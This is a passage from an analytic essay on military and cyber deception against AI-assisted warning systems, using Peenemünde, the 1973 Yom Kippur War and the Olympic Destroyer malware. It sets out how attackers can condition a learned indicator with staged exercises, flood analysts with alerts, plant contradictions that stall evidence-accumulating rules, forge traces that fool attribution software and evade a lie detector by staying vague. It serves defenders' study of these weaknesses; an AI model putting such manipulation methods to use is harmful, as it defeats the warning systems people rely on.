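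The RAF lost 40 bombers at Peenemünde, 29 of them from the third wave, and one Mosquito at Berlin. The two bomber groups in the third wave lost more than 17 percent of their aircraft, while the rest of the force lost under 3 percent. The eight aircraft that flew the diversion seem to have given several hundred others a fairly safe passage. The diversion doesn't explain the whole difference in losses, though, because some German fighters were using new upward-firing guns that night and found bombers on their way home.

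Changing the alarm threshold would not have helped the Germans here, because they correctly expected a raid but mistook its target. Keeping some fighters back until the target was certain would have limited the damage, but it would have weakened the defence if Berlin had been the real target.

### Egypt's exercises in 1973

Egypt used exercises on a much larger scale, and supported them with a false explanation that Israel was ready to believe. From 1968 the Egyptian army held exercises every spring and autumn. The autumn 1973 exercise was scheduled for 1 to 7 October, and its theme was a crossing of the Suez Canal. On 6 October the army actually crossed the canal, while Syria attacked the Golan Heights.

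The exercise explained almost everything Israeli observers could see. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October, as it would in an ordinary exercise. Over several weeks, convoys had carried bridging equipment to the canal, hidden some of it there, and driven back west. Combat units moved up to the sand rampart on the Egyptian bank to train, then withdrew, leaving some of their men behind. Soldiers without helmets swam and fished in the canal until the morning of the attack.

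The written orders also made the plan look like an exercise, because they gave its aim as the conquest of the whole Sinai peninsula in seven days, which was plainly beyond the Egyptian army. Most of the army believed it was an exercise. Division commanders learned the date of the war on 3 October, and platoon commanders learned of it six hours before the attack. An Israeli agent who questioned an Egyptian captain that week would have been told, sincerely but wrongly, that it was an exercise.

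Israeli military intelligence had its own reason to accept the explanation. It believed that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the conception". Military intelligence noticed more radio traffic than a peacetime exercise called for and an exceptional number of troops gathered near the canal, but it still rated war very unlikely.

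The best evidence came from the Soviets. Egypt and Syria had told them that war was coming, and they asked to fly their embassy families out. Late on 4 October Israel learned of the aircraft sent to fetch the families, but nobody at the next morning's staff meeting could explain it. By then five of the six senior Israeli analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war highly likely or certain, but the leaders who relied on their directorate didn't know that. The leaders received definite word of an attack at about 4:30 a.m. on 6 October. The warning put the start at 6 p.m., but the attack began at 2:05 p.m.

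*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) compares the conception with AI that selects and ranks reports before an analyst reads them. In both cases, an assumption makes contrary evidence look unimportant. The comparison fits conditioning well. A model trained on five years of harmless Egyptian manoeuvres would have had good statistical grounds to rank the canal reports near the bottom, and the analysts who disagreed might never have seen them.

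### The disputed alert of spring 1973

The usual explanation for Israel's calm in October 1973 includes an alarm that spring, when reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war in a redeployment called Blue-White. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, said no war would come, and none came that May. In the usual account, Israel also called up some reservists, at great cost to the treasury.

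The political damage lasted longer. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) reports that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and that Dayan and Elazar were then reluctant to challenge him. When similar signs appeared in September, military intelligence called them false alarms.

Whether the spring alarm was false depends on why Egypt didn't attack, and historians and journalists give four different accounts:

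| Why no war came that spring | Was an attack really planned? | What this makes of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's preparations deterred Egypt and Syria | Yes | Correct, and it prevented a war |
| Syria's president asked for a delay so that his army could absorb new Soviet weapons | Yes | Correct, but it changed nothing |
| The Soviet Union pressed Egypt and Syria to hold off | Yes | Correct, but it changed nothing |
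| No attack was imminent | Not for that spring | Mostly a later misreading of long-term planning |

Israel and the West have long accepted the first view. QOSHE gives the second and concludes that Zeira was right for the wrong reasons. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* gives the third.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses records of Israeli government and general staff meetings to argue for the fourth. In them, Israel's leaders did not treat war as imminent. They took measures for the medium and long term, and the reservists came in for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The leaders' alarm had really come from the arrival of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft in Egypt in April, which met the conception's own condition for war. The government told the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer. It was right about the date, but the army ignored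 the instruction when the time came.

I find this argument persuasive about the Israeli side, because minutes taken at the time are better evidence of what leaders thought than memoirs written after a disaster. It is less conclusive about Egypt's intentions, because there it relies on Egyptian memoirs, and historians still lack the Egyptian archives. If the argument is right, the standard story that a costly false alarm made Israel slower to react is partly a myth. Zeira's reputation may still have grown, since the people who deferred to him in September were relying on what they believed had happened in May.

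### When a successful warning counts as a false alarm

The spring alert is a case of the warning paradox only in the first account in the table, where the response to the warning stopped the attack. Some reports describe another case in early 2023, in which Hamas cancelled an attack planned for Passover.

The paradox gives wrong labels to a system that learns from its own record, because a correct warning that prevents an attack is logged as a false alarm. In the invented border example, before the exercises began, there were 100 real preparations for attack in 10,000 weeks. The indicator appeared in 90 of them and in 495 quiet weeks, so the system raised 585 alerts. If the defender's response led the attacker to call off 70 of the 90 attacks, the log would contain 585 alerts and 20 attacks, a success rate of 3.4 percent, even though 15 percent of the alerts were correct.

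The alarm threshold on this border is just under 5 percent. A model trained on the log will therefore stop raising alerts for this indicator, and the 70 attacks that the alerts used to prevent will go ahead. The next round of training will correct the mistake, but only because the attacks have happened. The log becomes more misleading as the defender's response becomes more effective.

Any agency can also use the paradox to excuse its false alarms by claiming that they frightened off an attacker, and the claim is hard to disprove. People still disagree about whether Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 deterred an attack, even after fifty years and with the minutes of the Israeli meetings available. A defender who accepted every such claim would never learn that a system was raising too many alerts.

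### Alert fatigue

The calculations so far assume that somebody checks every alert with equal care. But when analysts watching computer networks for intrusions get too many alerts, they check less thoroughly, take longer, or stop checking. This is known in computer security as alert fatigue.

An attacker can make a team miss a real alert without changing anyone's beliefs about how likely alerts are to be real. Suppose a team can examine 50 alerts a day and receives 50, one of them real. An attacker who triggers another 450 that look much the same cuts the chance that the team examines the real one from 100 percent to 10 percent. On a computer network this can take very little effort, because a script can trigger alerts all night. Doing it with troops takes much more effort, and jamming and fake radio traffic fall somewhere in between.

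Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of alerts to review, but it also lets an attacker do more without being noticed. Software can close alerts that look like obvious false alarms, which helps until the attacker learns what these look like and disguises the real intrusion as one. It is safer to have a person examine a random sample of the closed alerts, using the kind of checks described in the previous section.

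### Indicators that are hard to fake

A defender can reduce the effect of conditioning by relying more on indicators that are expensive to stage. Suppose the attacker on the invented border can spend 21 units a year on deception. An exercise that produces the usual indicator costs 1 unit a week, so the attacker can stage 21 extra weeks a year and lower the ratio from 18 to 2. A second indicator, such as closing the railways to civilian traffic, also has a ratio of 18 but costs 21 units a week to stage. The attacker can stage it for only one week a year, which raises its frequency in quiet weeks from 5 percent to about 7 percent and lowers its ratio to about 13. Past data alone would give the two indicators the same weight, even though the attacker can weaken the first far more easily.

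An attacker may fake a warning sign even when doing so is expensive. Egypt called up 140,000 reservists partly for show, though few analysts would have considered that cheap. Exercises also train the troops who take part, so a state that does plan to attack gets some value from the money it spends on them. And expensive steps often come late, when the defender may have little time left to respond.

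Some signs are useful because the attacker doesn't control them. Egypt and Syria agreed reluctantly to the departure of the Soviet families, and could hardly have staged it every autumn. Others are useful because the attacker needs them for the attack itself. Convoys drove to the canal for every exercise, so Israeli observers could have learned little from them, but the equipment that stayed behind was harder to explain. A system is harder to condition if it counts what remains after each exercise and compares that with earlier exercises rather than ordinary weeks. This requires sensors that can see what remains, and Egypt hid much of it.

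### Cheaper responses

If full mobilisation is the only possible response, a false alarm is costly and the threshold has to be high. The defender can justify a much lower threshold by using a smaller response. Suppose a partial measure on the invented border costs a tenth as much as a full alert and prevents half of the extra damage that a miss would cause. The required likelihood ratio drops from about 5 to about 1, so the conditioned indicator, with its ratio of 2, is enough to trigger the measure. Over 10,000 weeks, the total cost is about 1,550, compared with 2,000 if the defender ignores the indicator. This recovers about a third of the loss caused by the exercises, though the total is still far above the 695 from before them.

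Elazar did something similar in 1973. On 26 September he moved a tank battalion to the Golan Heights, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. On 5 October he cancelled leave, put the armed forces on their highest alert and sent the rest of the battalion's armoured brigade to join it. Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, sees this as a clear approach to risk management because Elazar acted on the size of the danger as well as its estimated probability. By noon on 6 October Israel had 177 tanks on the Golan, and without the reinforcements it would probably have lost the area.

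The same measures helped much less in the Sinai. Elazar did not call up the reserves, because he still expected a day or two of warning. The armoured brigades in the Sinai were also on alert, but they had not moved into their planned defensive positions when the Egyptians crossed. The brigade he sent north came from the Sinai force, and its replacements had to fly in without their tanks. Small measures therefore need rehearsal. An attacker who can predict them may also use a false alarm to draw forces away, as the RAF did over Berlin.

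### Records that say why an alarm was false

In logs that mark each alert as true or false, the "false" label covers very different events. These include a faulty sensor, an ordinary parade, an exercise staged to wear the defender down, and an attack that was planned and then cancelled. Operators should repair the sensor, teach the system to recognise parades, and keep the staged exercise as evidence of what the opponent is trying to do. They should count the alert for the cancelled attack as a correct warning.

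Often nobody will know which label is right, and the record should reflect that uncertainty. If the evidence suggests a 40 percent chance that an alert caught a real preparation, the training data can count it as four-tenths of an attack and six-tenths of a quiet week. The operators can revise the figure if new evidence emerges, such as a defector's account or a newly opened archive. In the example with 70 cancelled attacks, even rough estimates could keep the success rate above the threshold. If the reviewers counted each cancelled attack as only three-tenths of an attack, and every other false alarm as zero, the recorded rate would be 7 percent.

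In practice, reviewers can't separate cancelled attacks from other false alarms so cleanly, and the agency that raised an alert has an incentive to say it prevented an attack. Someone outside the agency should therefore assign the labels and ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the alert, such as an intercepted order to stand down. The opponent's silence after the alert is not enough, because an opponent that had never planned an attack would be just as silent.

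## Deciding in time when evidence has been made to conflict

An attacker can make a warning sign worthless by staging repeated exercises, but this takes months and a lot of troops. The attacker can instead leave the sign alone and plant false evidence that conflicts with it. For instance, satellite images might show a brigade's tanks gathering near the border while a double agent reports that the brigade is about to go home. The false report works if it keeps the defender waiting for more evidence until there is no time left to prepare, even if it doesn't convince the defender that no attack is coming.

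### Delay as an aim of deception

American officers learn this kind of deception from a U.S. Army manual, *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019). It says that ambiguity-increasing deception can make an enemy put off a decision "until it is too late to prevent friendly mission success", or leave the enemy with a dilemma that has no acceptable solution. The Army released the manual without restriction, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, so other countries' planners can read it too.

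The manual tells planners to work out how long a false sign will take to pass through the enemy's sensors and analysts to the decision-maker, then add the time the enemy needs to decide and act. A planner who wants to cause delay can use the same figures to estimate how long the confusion must last.

According to the manual, this kind of deception usually works best against decision-makers who are indecisive and avoid risk. Officials who set a very high alarm threshold out of caution make their software vulnerable to it too.

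Confusing a defender is also easier than misleading one. The manual calls misleading deception harder to plan, because it takes detailed knowledge of how the enemy collects and handles intelligence. To mislead a defender, the attacker has to make most channels support the same wrong explanation, whereas one false report in one channel may be enough to create a contradiction. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) draws on research by the defence analyst Mark Cancian to make the similar point that even a partly fooled enemy will hesitate, "squandering precious decision time".

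### How a few weak reports can use up the time

A system can decide when to raise an alert by adding up evidence until the total passes a threshold. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the standard method in 1945, and the Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* explains it plainly. The method takes the logarithm of each likelihood ratio, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition.

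Suppose a defender in a crisis puts the probability of an attack at 50 percent and will mobilise when it reaches 95 percent. The odds have to rise from 1:1 to 19:1, so the log odds have to rise from 0 to 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19. Each day's reports add 0.6 to the log odds, so the total passes 2.94 on day 5. The attack will come on day 10 and preparation takes three days, so the defender must decide by day 7 and has two days to spare.

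Now the attacker plants reports that subtract 0.4 a day from the evidence, so the total grows by only 0.2 a day and doesn't reach 2.94 until day 15.

| Day | Probability of attack without planted reports | Probability of attack with planted reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 86% | 65% |
| 5 | 95%, alert | 73% |
| 7 (decision deadline) | | 80% |
| 10 (attack) | | 88% |
| 15 | | 95%, alert |

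The planted reports can be quite weak evidence. To subtract 0.4, a day's false reports only have to look one and a half times as likely when no attack is coming as when one is. One day's reports would hardly change an analyst's mind, but a week of them deprives the defender of the chance to prepare.

On day 7 the defender puts the probability of attack at 80 percent but does nothing. Requiring 95 percent on the last possible day makes sense only if a needless mobilisation is 19 times as bad as an attack on an unprepared country. Few governments would agree that it is. A high threshold is easier to justify on day 2, when the defender can still wait for better evidence and act on it.

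The example also assumes that the defender begins at even odds. A defender who begins at 1 percent needs a total of about 7.5, which takes 13 days at 0.6 a day, so the alert comes too late even if nobody plants anything. Strategic warning helps because it raises the starting probability before the crisis begins.

Every false report carries some risk of exposure, so an attacker will want to plant no more than it needs. It could save its next contradictory report until the defender was about to act, if it could estimate when that would be. *Inverse Quickest Change Detection* (2026) proposes a way for a radar's target to estimate how close the radar is to declaring a detection by watching the radar's actions, even if the target doesn't know the radar's threshold. Governments react less often and less regularly than radars, though, so a similar estimate for a warning system would be much rougher.

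Strict limits on false alarms can make stalling easier. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies a detector that adds up evidence in much the same way. Normally, the delay before it detects a change grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds a fixed number of days. But an adversary who knows the limit and keeps its activity close enough to normal can make the delay grow in proportion to that average time, so the same reduction in false alarms makes the delay roughly a hundred times as long. Few armies could prepare an invasion that quietly, but an intruder on a computer network might.

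### A rule that waits for a clear winner

The example has only two possibilities, attack or no attack. Analysts usually have several explanations to compare, and software can withhold judgement while the leading ones have similar scores. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) describes one such rule. A language model suggests explanations for a pattern of events, and the software gives each a score between 0 and 1, based partly on experts' estimates of how well the explanation's elements fit together. The system accepts an explanation only if its score reaches a threshold and is well above the score of every incompatible explanation. Otherwise it withholds judgement and lists the explanations still under consideration, along with the evidence that would distinguish between them.

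There are good reasons for such a rule. Pareschi worries that when people and AI tools work together, whichever reaches a confident answer first tends to settle the matter for the rest. An attacker can take advantage of this by supplying the answer. He describes three patterns of deception:

- In mimicry, the attacker imitates another known group, and the defender responds to the wrong opponent.
- In obfuscation, the attacker produces evidence that fits no explanation well and keeps the rivals in conflict, which "defers commitment indefinitely".
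- In misdirection by overcommitment, the attacker picks a wrong explanation that the defender is likely to accept and strengthens it until it passes every test.

A demanding rule makes mimicry and overcommitment, which are both forms of misleading deception, harder but not impossible. It also makes it easier to use obfuscation, which deceives by increasing ambiguity.

Pareschi's cyber example shows how this happens. Over six months, an intruder gets into an organisation through a supplier's software update, stays inactive for about ninety days, and steals login details. It then copies data out during routine backups, when heavy traffic hides the transfer. The software scores three explanations:

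| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated criminals | 0.832 |
| A patient state intelligence operation | 0.812 |
| A state posing as criminals | 0.799 |

All three explanations pass the threshold of 0.75, but the rule also requires a lead of 0.10, and the criminal explanation leads by only 0.020. The system therefore suspends judgement. Pareschi counts this as a success because, in his scenario, a system that simply chose the top-scoring explanation would have wrongly blamed criminals.

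The intruder also benefits, since it can keep copying data while the system waits. Suppose investigators then find evidence that raises the state intelligence explanation to 0.92 and leaves both rivals at 0.80. The lead is now 0.12, above the 0.10 threshold, so the system would accept that explanation. If the intruder leaves a forged ransom note that raises one rival to 0.83, the lead falls to 0.09 and the system suspends judgement again, even though that rival is still less plausible than the true explanation.

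The required lead also grows with the threshold, which Pareschi recommends setting high when a wrong conclusion would be very harmful. So the highest-stakes decisions can be the easiest to stall. He allows a low threshold where delay is the greater danger, but someone has to choose it beforehand, and the rule doesn't change it as time runs out.

Pareschi calls his demonstrations "stylized". The software calculates the scores, but the scenario and the experts' estimates are illustrative, not data from a real intrusion. He also warns that common tools for comparing texts can give high similarity scores to sentences that contradict each other. This is a problem for a system meant to weigh conflicting reports, although current language models handle contradiction much better than the simple word-averaging tool used in his cyber example. The example shows that an attacker could stall such a rule,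 but not how often a real system would stall.

### Acting before the explanations are settled

To avoid paralysis, Pareschi proposes acting at once on any measure that suits every explanation still being considered, and holding back only the measures that depend on one of them. His example is an outbreak of respiratory illness with three possible explanations, which score 0.834, 0.783 and 0.764, too close for the system to choose. They differ on whether the main cause is people ignoring precautions, commuting or bad ventilation, but all three involve infection at work and at home. Health officials can therefore improve workplace ventilation and sick leave immediately. Changes to the transport system and campaigns aimed at particular groups can wait for better evidence.

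He doesn't apply the idea to his cyber example, but he easily could. Blocking the compromised update and replacing the stolen passwords make sense whether the intruder is a criminal or a spy.

For a military warning system, the same reasoning means adding up the explanations that call for the same response. Suppose the system gives these probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 35% |
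| Attack in the centre | 30% |
| Attack in the south | 20% |
| An exercise | 15% |

No explanation is much more probable than the others, so a system that waits for one to stand out gives no warning, even though the probability of an attack somewhere is 85 percent. The defender can call up reserves now and decide later where to send them. An attacker then gains much less by planting conflicting evidence about where the attack will come, because the defender can start preparing without knowing the location.

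An attacker who expects this response can plant an explanation that makes the shared measure dangerous. It might spread signs that its leaders fear an attack and would strike first if they saw the defender mobilise. Calling up reserves is then right if the other side is planning an attack, but disastrous if it is only frightened. The Army manual describes this sort of dilemma. The defender can still take measures that suit both possibilities, such as spreading out aircraft, flying more reconnaissance and protecting headquarters, but these give less protection than mobilising.

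The method also depends on the list of explanations, because a measure that suits every explanation listed may be useless against one that the language model failed to suggest. Pareschi wants human analysts to add explanations the model has missed, and he concedes that no method can fully protect against an attacker who has studied it.

### Lowering the threshold as the deadline approaches

At some point the defender has to decide about the expensive measures too. Frazier and Yu prove in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that someone who faces a deadline should demand less evidence as it approaches. Waiting is worthwhile only if new evidence can still change the decision. In their model, the observer accepts one hypothesis when its probability rises above an upper threshold, and accepts the other when that probability falls below a lower one. The thresholds move towards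 each other over time and eventually meet, so the observer always decides.

The proof assumes that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as making a wrong decision. Someone who knows nothing can guess between two hypotheses and be wrong half the time, so if missing the deadline were less bad than that, letting time run out could be better than guessing. The assumption is easy to accept in military warning, because missing the deadline when an attack is coming does the same harm as wrongly deciding that no attack is coming.

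*Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) finds that the best test uses one threshold while more observations can still arrive and a different one for the last observation. The final threshold depends only on the prior probabilities and how much harm each error does, so it is the same as the previous section's rule for raising an alert. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the defender should act on day 7 at any probability above about 5 percent. Even if the two errors are equally harmful, the final threshold is 50 percent, so the defender in the example, at 80 percent, should still act.

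A falling threshold would have alerted that defender in time. Suppose the threshold stays at 95 percent through day 4, then drops to 85 on day 5, 75 on day 6 and 65 on day 7. With honest evidence, the alert still comes on day 5. With the planted reports, the probability is 77 percent on day 6, which is above that day's threshold, so the system raises an alert one day before the deadline.

The defender should write this schedule down before the crisis. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) describes an experiment in which people had limited time to judge the movement of a canoe. The best threshold stayed level for most of the time and then fell quickly. Most participants lowered their thresholds, but they didn't follow that pattern. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a general staff would behave, but officials in a real crisis would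 probably find it even harder to get the timing right.

The schedule should also leave a margin before the deadline. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a statistical test that maximizes the chance of reaching a decision by a fixed time. The test tends to decide at the last moment because its design gives no extra weight to deciding sooner, and in one standard case it can never decide early. A warning system designed this way would warn too late if the attacker acted a day earlier than planned.

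The defender usually doesn't know the date of the attack. In 1973, the attack time given in Israel's final warning was wrong by about four hours. Frazier and Yu's proof covers an uncertain deadline, provided the observer knows how likely each date is and the date is independent of the evidence. An attacker can break the second condition by attacking earlier when it sees the defender becoming suspicious. Planning for the earliest plausible date is safer. If the attack could come on day 8, the defender has to decide by day 5.

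### What a lower threshold costs

A lower threshold is easier to trigger falsely. If the evidence is honest and the likelihood ratios are right, at most one in 19 harmless crises that start at even odds will ever push the system to 95 percent, but up to one in three can push it to 75 percent. An attacker can also cause a false alarm sooner. Fake signs that add 0.6 a day to the natural log-odds take five days to push the system to 95 percent, but only two to push it to 75 percent.

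A falling threshold limits this risk, because it is low only when the deadline is near. But an attacker can fake a deadline too, by issuing an ultimatum that expires on Friday or letting a double agent report an invasion date. According to the U.S. Army manual, in the year before the 1973 war one source repeatedly gave Israel a date for the start of fighting, and each date passed quietly. A system that lowered its threshold before every such date would produce repeated false alarms. The defender should therefore base its deadline on things that are hard to fake, such as tides, weather, and how long the other side can keep its reservists in the field.

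### Steps approved in advance

A defender can also postpone the deadline by shortening the final stage of preparation. Suppose two of the three days' work consists of steps that are easy to undo, such as recalling crews from leave, fuelling vehicles and moving ammunition. The government agrees beforehand that commanders may take these steps once the probability of attack passes 70 percent. Even with the planted reports, the probability passes that threshold on day 5, and the steps are complete by day 7. The last day's work doesn't have to begin until day 9, by which time the probability has reached 86 percent.

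This gives the defender two more days of evidence before the expensive decision. The defender still needs a lower final threshold, because 86 percent is short of 95.

Approval in advance also saves the time ministers would need to meet and agree. If that takes a day, an alert on day 7 comes too late, and the software has to raise it by day 6. An attacker who follows the Army's advice will have included that delay in its plans.

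The steps must be ones the other side is unlikely to mistake for preparations to attack, and somebody needs the authority to reverse them. Without that authority, an attacker can use an easily produced contradiction to keep crews and vehicles on alert for weeks, because nobody will want to be the one who stands them down. An expiry date helps, as long as a commander can renew the order when the evidence supports it.

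### Contradictions as evidence of an attack

The calculation in the example treats each planted report as a genuine sign of peace. That is a mistake if the defender has reason to think the attacker would plant it. Reassurance that an attacker would offer anyway, like India's denials before its nuclear tests, is almost no evidence of peace, so the system shouldn't subtract anything for it. Without the daily subtraction of 0.4, the alert comes on day 5 again. But genuine reassurance also stops counting, so harmless crises will be harder to end.

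A sudden rise in contradictions can itself be an indicator of attack. Suppose conflicts between channels increase sharply in half of the crises that end in an attack and in a tenth of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which adds 1.6 to the total. On day 7 this raises the total from 1.4 to 3.0, just above the 2.94 that the defender needs. The planted reports have lowered the total by 2.8 by then, so noticing the rise recovers more than half of the loss.

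The figures of a half and a tenth are invented, and a real defender would struggle to estimate the true ones. It would need years of records of how often its channels disagree, including some from periods before real attacks. Contradictions also have innocent causes. A crisis produces rumours, ministries sometimes contradict each other because they really disagree, and a new data source may conflict with the old ones until someone corrects its errors. An attacker can also get the defender used to contradictions by planting harmless ones in quiet months, or increase them so gradually that there is no sudden rise to notice.

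The Army manual takes a similar approach to detecting deception. It tells staff to compare an enemy's actions with its known patterns and to take seriously an analyst's feeling that "something is amiss". If they suspect deception, a working group should try to reconstruct the enemy's plan and look for evidence that would confirm it. This is sensible but takes time, and a working group without its own deadline could cause the delay that the attacker wanted.

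Defenders can decide faster by seeking evidence that the attacker didn't choose to supply. Budkuley and Choudhari (2026), in *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, model a sender who designs ambiguous signals to delay the moment when a receiver notices a change. Their example is an investment fund that hides an asset's failure from a rating agency while it sells. After each signal, the agency decides whether another audit of its own is worth the cost. They conclude that the fund never gains more from deception when the agency chooses its audits this way, and may gain less. The result is theoretical, and it assumes that the sender settles its methods at the start and that the receiver knows them, which most defenders can't expect.

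In the invasion example, one good check could make up for a week of planted reports. On day 6 the total is 1.2. If a reconnaissance flight finds ammunition stacked beside the guns, and this is six times as likely before an attack as otherwise, the total rises by 1.8 to 3.0. The flight may also find nothing useful, so it is best to order it when the contradictions first appear, while there is time to try something else.

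Of these remedies, steps approved in advance are the best place to start, because they do little harm if the alarm is false and don't require the defender to know which reports are fake. A falling threshold is also useful, because without one the system can still wait past the deadline. Counting contradictions is the least reliable remedy, and for now it is better used to decide when to order a check than to trigger an alert.

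### A forged trail at the Winter Olympics

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using planted contradictions to stall a deployed AI warning system. It may still have happened, since a defender might keep such a failure secret or never discover its cause. The argument for taking the tactic seriously rests on military doctrine, older deceptions and calculations like those above.

The closest case with good public evidence is Olympic Destroyer, a malicious program that disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found contradictory evidence about who made it and concluded that the makers had planted some of that evidence to frustrate analysts. Within days, research teams had found features associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* by CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre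 linked to NATO.

One of the false clues fooled software that the security company Kaspersky used to compare new malicious programs with known ones. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying that traces of the tools used to build the program gave a 100 percent match with Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. But the motive and methods didn't fit Lazarus. Kaspersky says this led its researchers to recheck each feature by hand, and that they found someone had forged the traces to produce the match.

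In this case the contradictions helped expose a deception, because they made people doubt a result that the software had presented as certain. The researchers were working out who had carried out a past attack, and they could take as long as they needed to check. A defender trying to predict an attack may have only until day 7.

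## Keeping true reports from being marked as lies

Forged evidence, like the false clues in the Olympic Destroyer malware, gives defenders a good reason to use software that flags possible deception. But some of the flags will be wrong, and an attacker benefits whenever a defender dismisses a true warning as a lie. The attacker may have to discredit the source first, unless the defender is already suspicious enough to dismiss the warning anyway.

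### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose a system receives 1,000 reports, and 5 percent of them are lies. Its detector flags 80 percent of the lies and 10 percent of the true reports.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True reports | 95 | 855 | 950 |

True reports are so much more common than lies that 95 of the 135 flags are wrong. A flag is informative, because it raises the probability that a report is a lie from 5 percent to about 30 percent, but a flagged report is still more likely to be true than false.

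The result depends heavily on how common lies are. If 30 percent of the reports were deceptive, the same detector would flag 240 lies and 70 true reports. At 1 percent, it would flag 8 lies and 99 true reports.

People can easily overestimate how often a hostile and secretive opponent lies. In *Deception*, a 1972 talk for American military planners, Davis and Grabo argued that even the Soviet Union could not lie to American presidents constantly without losing the credibility that deception requires. Soviet denials about missiles in Cuba could be believable only because such lies were rare.

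The rate can also jump just before an attack. For years, every Soviet announcement of military exercises in Eastern Europe had been accurate. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union announced more exercises as cover for its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia, and many American analysts reported them as real. According to Davis and Grabo, some studies written after the invasion still described the exercises as if they had taken place.

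### A test with the board game Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they have plenty of reasons to lie. In one set of twelve games, players marked 842 of their own 17,289 messages as lies, or just under 5 percent.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used these games to test a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true. It translates a proposal into moves on the board. Then it uses part of Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play Diplomacy, to estimate three things:

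- how much the recipient would gain by accepting if the sender kept the promise
- how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it
- how much the sender would gain if the recipient accepted

A small neural network combines these estimates with the wording of the message. For comparison, the researchers asked a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether each message was deceptive. They gave it the state of the board and the moves that Cicero expected the sender to make. The test used 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies.

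| | Share of lies caught (recall) | Share of flags that were right (precision) | True messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 55% | 9.5% | 412 |
| Detector using Cicero | 24% | 95% | 1 |

The language model flagged nearly half of the messages in the test, though only 8 percent were lies. A flagged message was hardly more likely to be a lie than one picked at random. Many of the model's errors came from treating any difference between a proposal and Cicero's predicted moves as a sign of lying, although a Diplomacy player usually has many honest options. A warning system that flags every departure from its forecast would make the same mistake.

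The other detector's flags were nearly always right, but it missed three-quarters of the lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal it could translate into moves, so a liar who knew how it worked could avoid detection by staying vague. Its precision also fell to 73 percent on a second, much larger collection of games, where reviewers checked the flagged promises against the moves players made.

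Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. An operator can measure a current model's error rate by running it on old reports that later proved true. The idea behind the more precise detector is also useful outside the game. An analyst can ask what the sender would gain if the defender believed the message, although no software can calculate the gains from a lie in a real crisis as exactly as Cicero can in the game.

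### Dropping a report or marking it

A system can drop flagged reports or pass them on with a mark. In the example with 1,000 reports, dropping them removes 40 lies and 95 true reports, a tenth of all the true ones. The loss may be much greater among warnings of attack, because these tend to contradict the other reports. Suppose 20 of the true reports warn of an attack and 12 of them are among the 95 wrongly flagged. The detector's error rate for true reports is still 10 percent, but the defender has lost more than half of the warnings.

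People often discard reports in the same way. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981), a former CIA analyst, describes research showing that people tend to make a yes-or-no decision about whether a source is reliable. They then ignore the reports they reject and treat the ones they accept as certain, even if they would have put their reliability at 80 percent.

Software can do better by reducing a report's weight. Suppose an honest source reports that a brigade is loading live ammunition in 40 percent of the weeks before an attack and 2 percent of quiet weeks. The likelihood ratio is 20. A deceptive source sends the same report in 10 percent of weeks, whether or not an attack is coming. If a flag means a 30 percent chance that the source is deceptive, the likelihood ratio of a flagged report is:

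(0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10) ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 0.31 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 7

If the probability of attack was 5 percent before the report arrived, the three ways of handling it give very different results:

| Treatment of the flagged report | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 1 | 5% |
| Pass it on with reduced weight | 7 | 27% |
| Treat it as certainly honest | 20 | 51% |

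The ratio of 7 depends on when a deceptive source would send such a report. If the attacker uses these lies only to cause false alarms, they might appear in 15 percent of quiet weeks and never before an attack. The ratio then falls to a little under 5, which is still far too much evidence to discard.

### Making an honest source look dishonest

Many systems will score sources by their past accuracy, and an attacker can lower the score of a source who never lies. Suppose an agent has been right in 19 of 20 reports. The attacker suspects that someone is watching a depot, so it loads ammunition there three times and unloads it a week later each time. The agent truthfully reports each loading and warns of an attack that doesn't come. Those three warnings count as errors, so the agent's record falls to 19 out of 23, or 83 percent, and a system that ignores sources below 90 percent will ignore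 the next warning. The source who repeatedly gave Israel wrong dates for the 1973 war may have lost credibility in a similar way, whether or not anyone intended it.

Operators can reduce this risk by scoring what an agent observed separately from what it concluded. In this example, the agent's observations were right 22 times out of 23. The attacker would then have to do something harder, such as forging a report in the agent's name and making sure the defender discovers the forgery.

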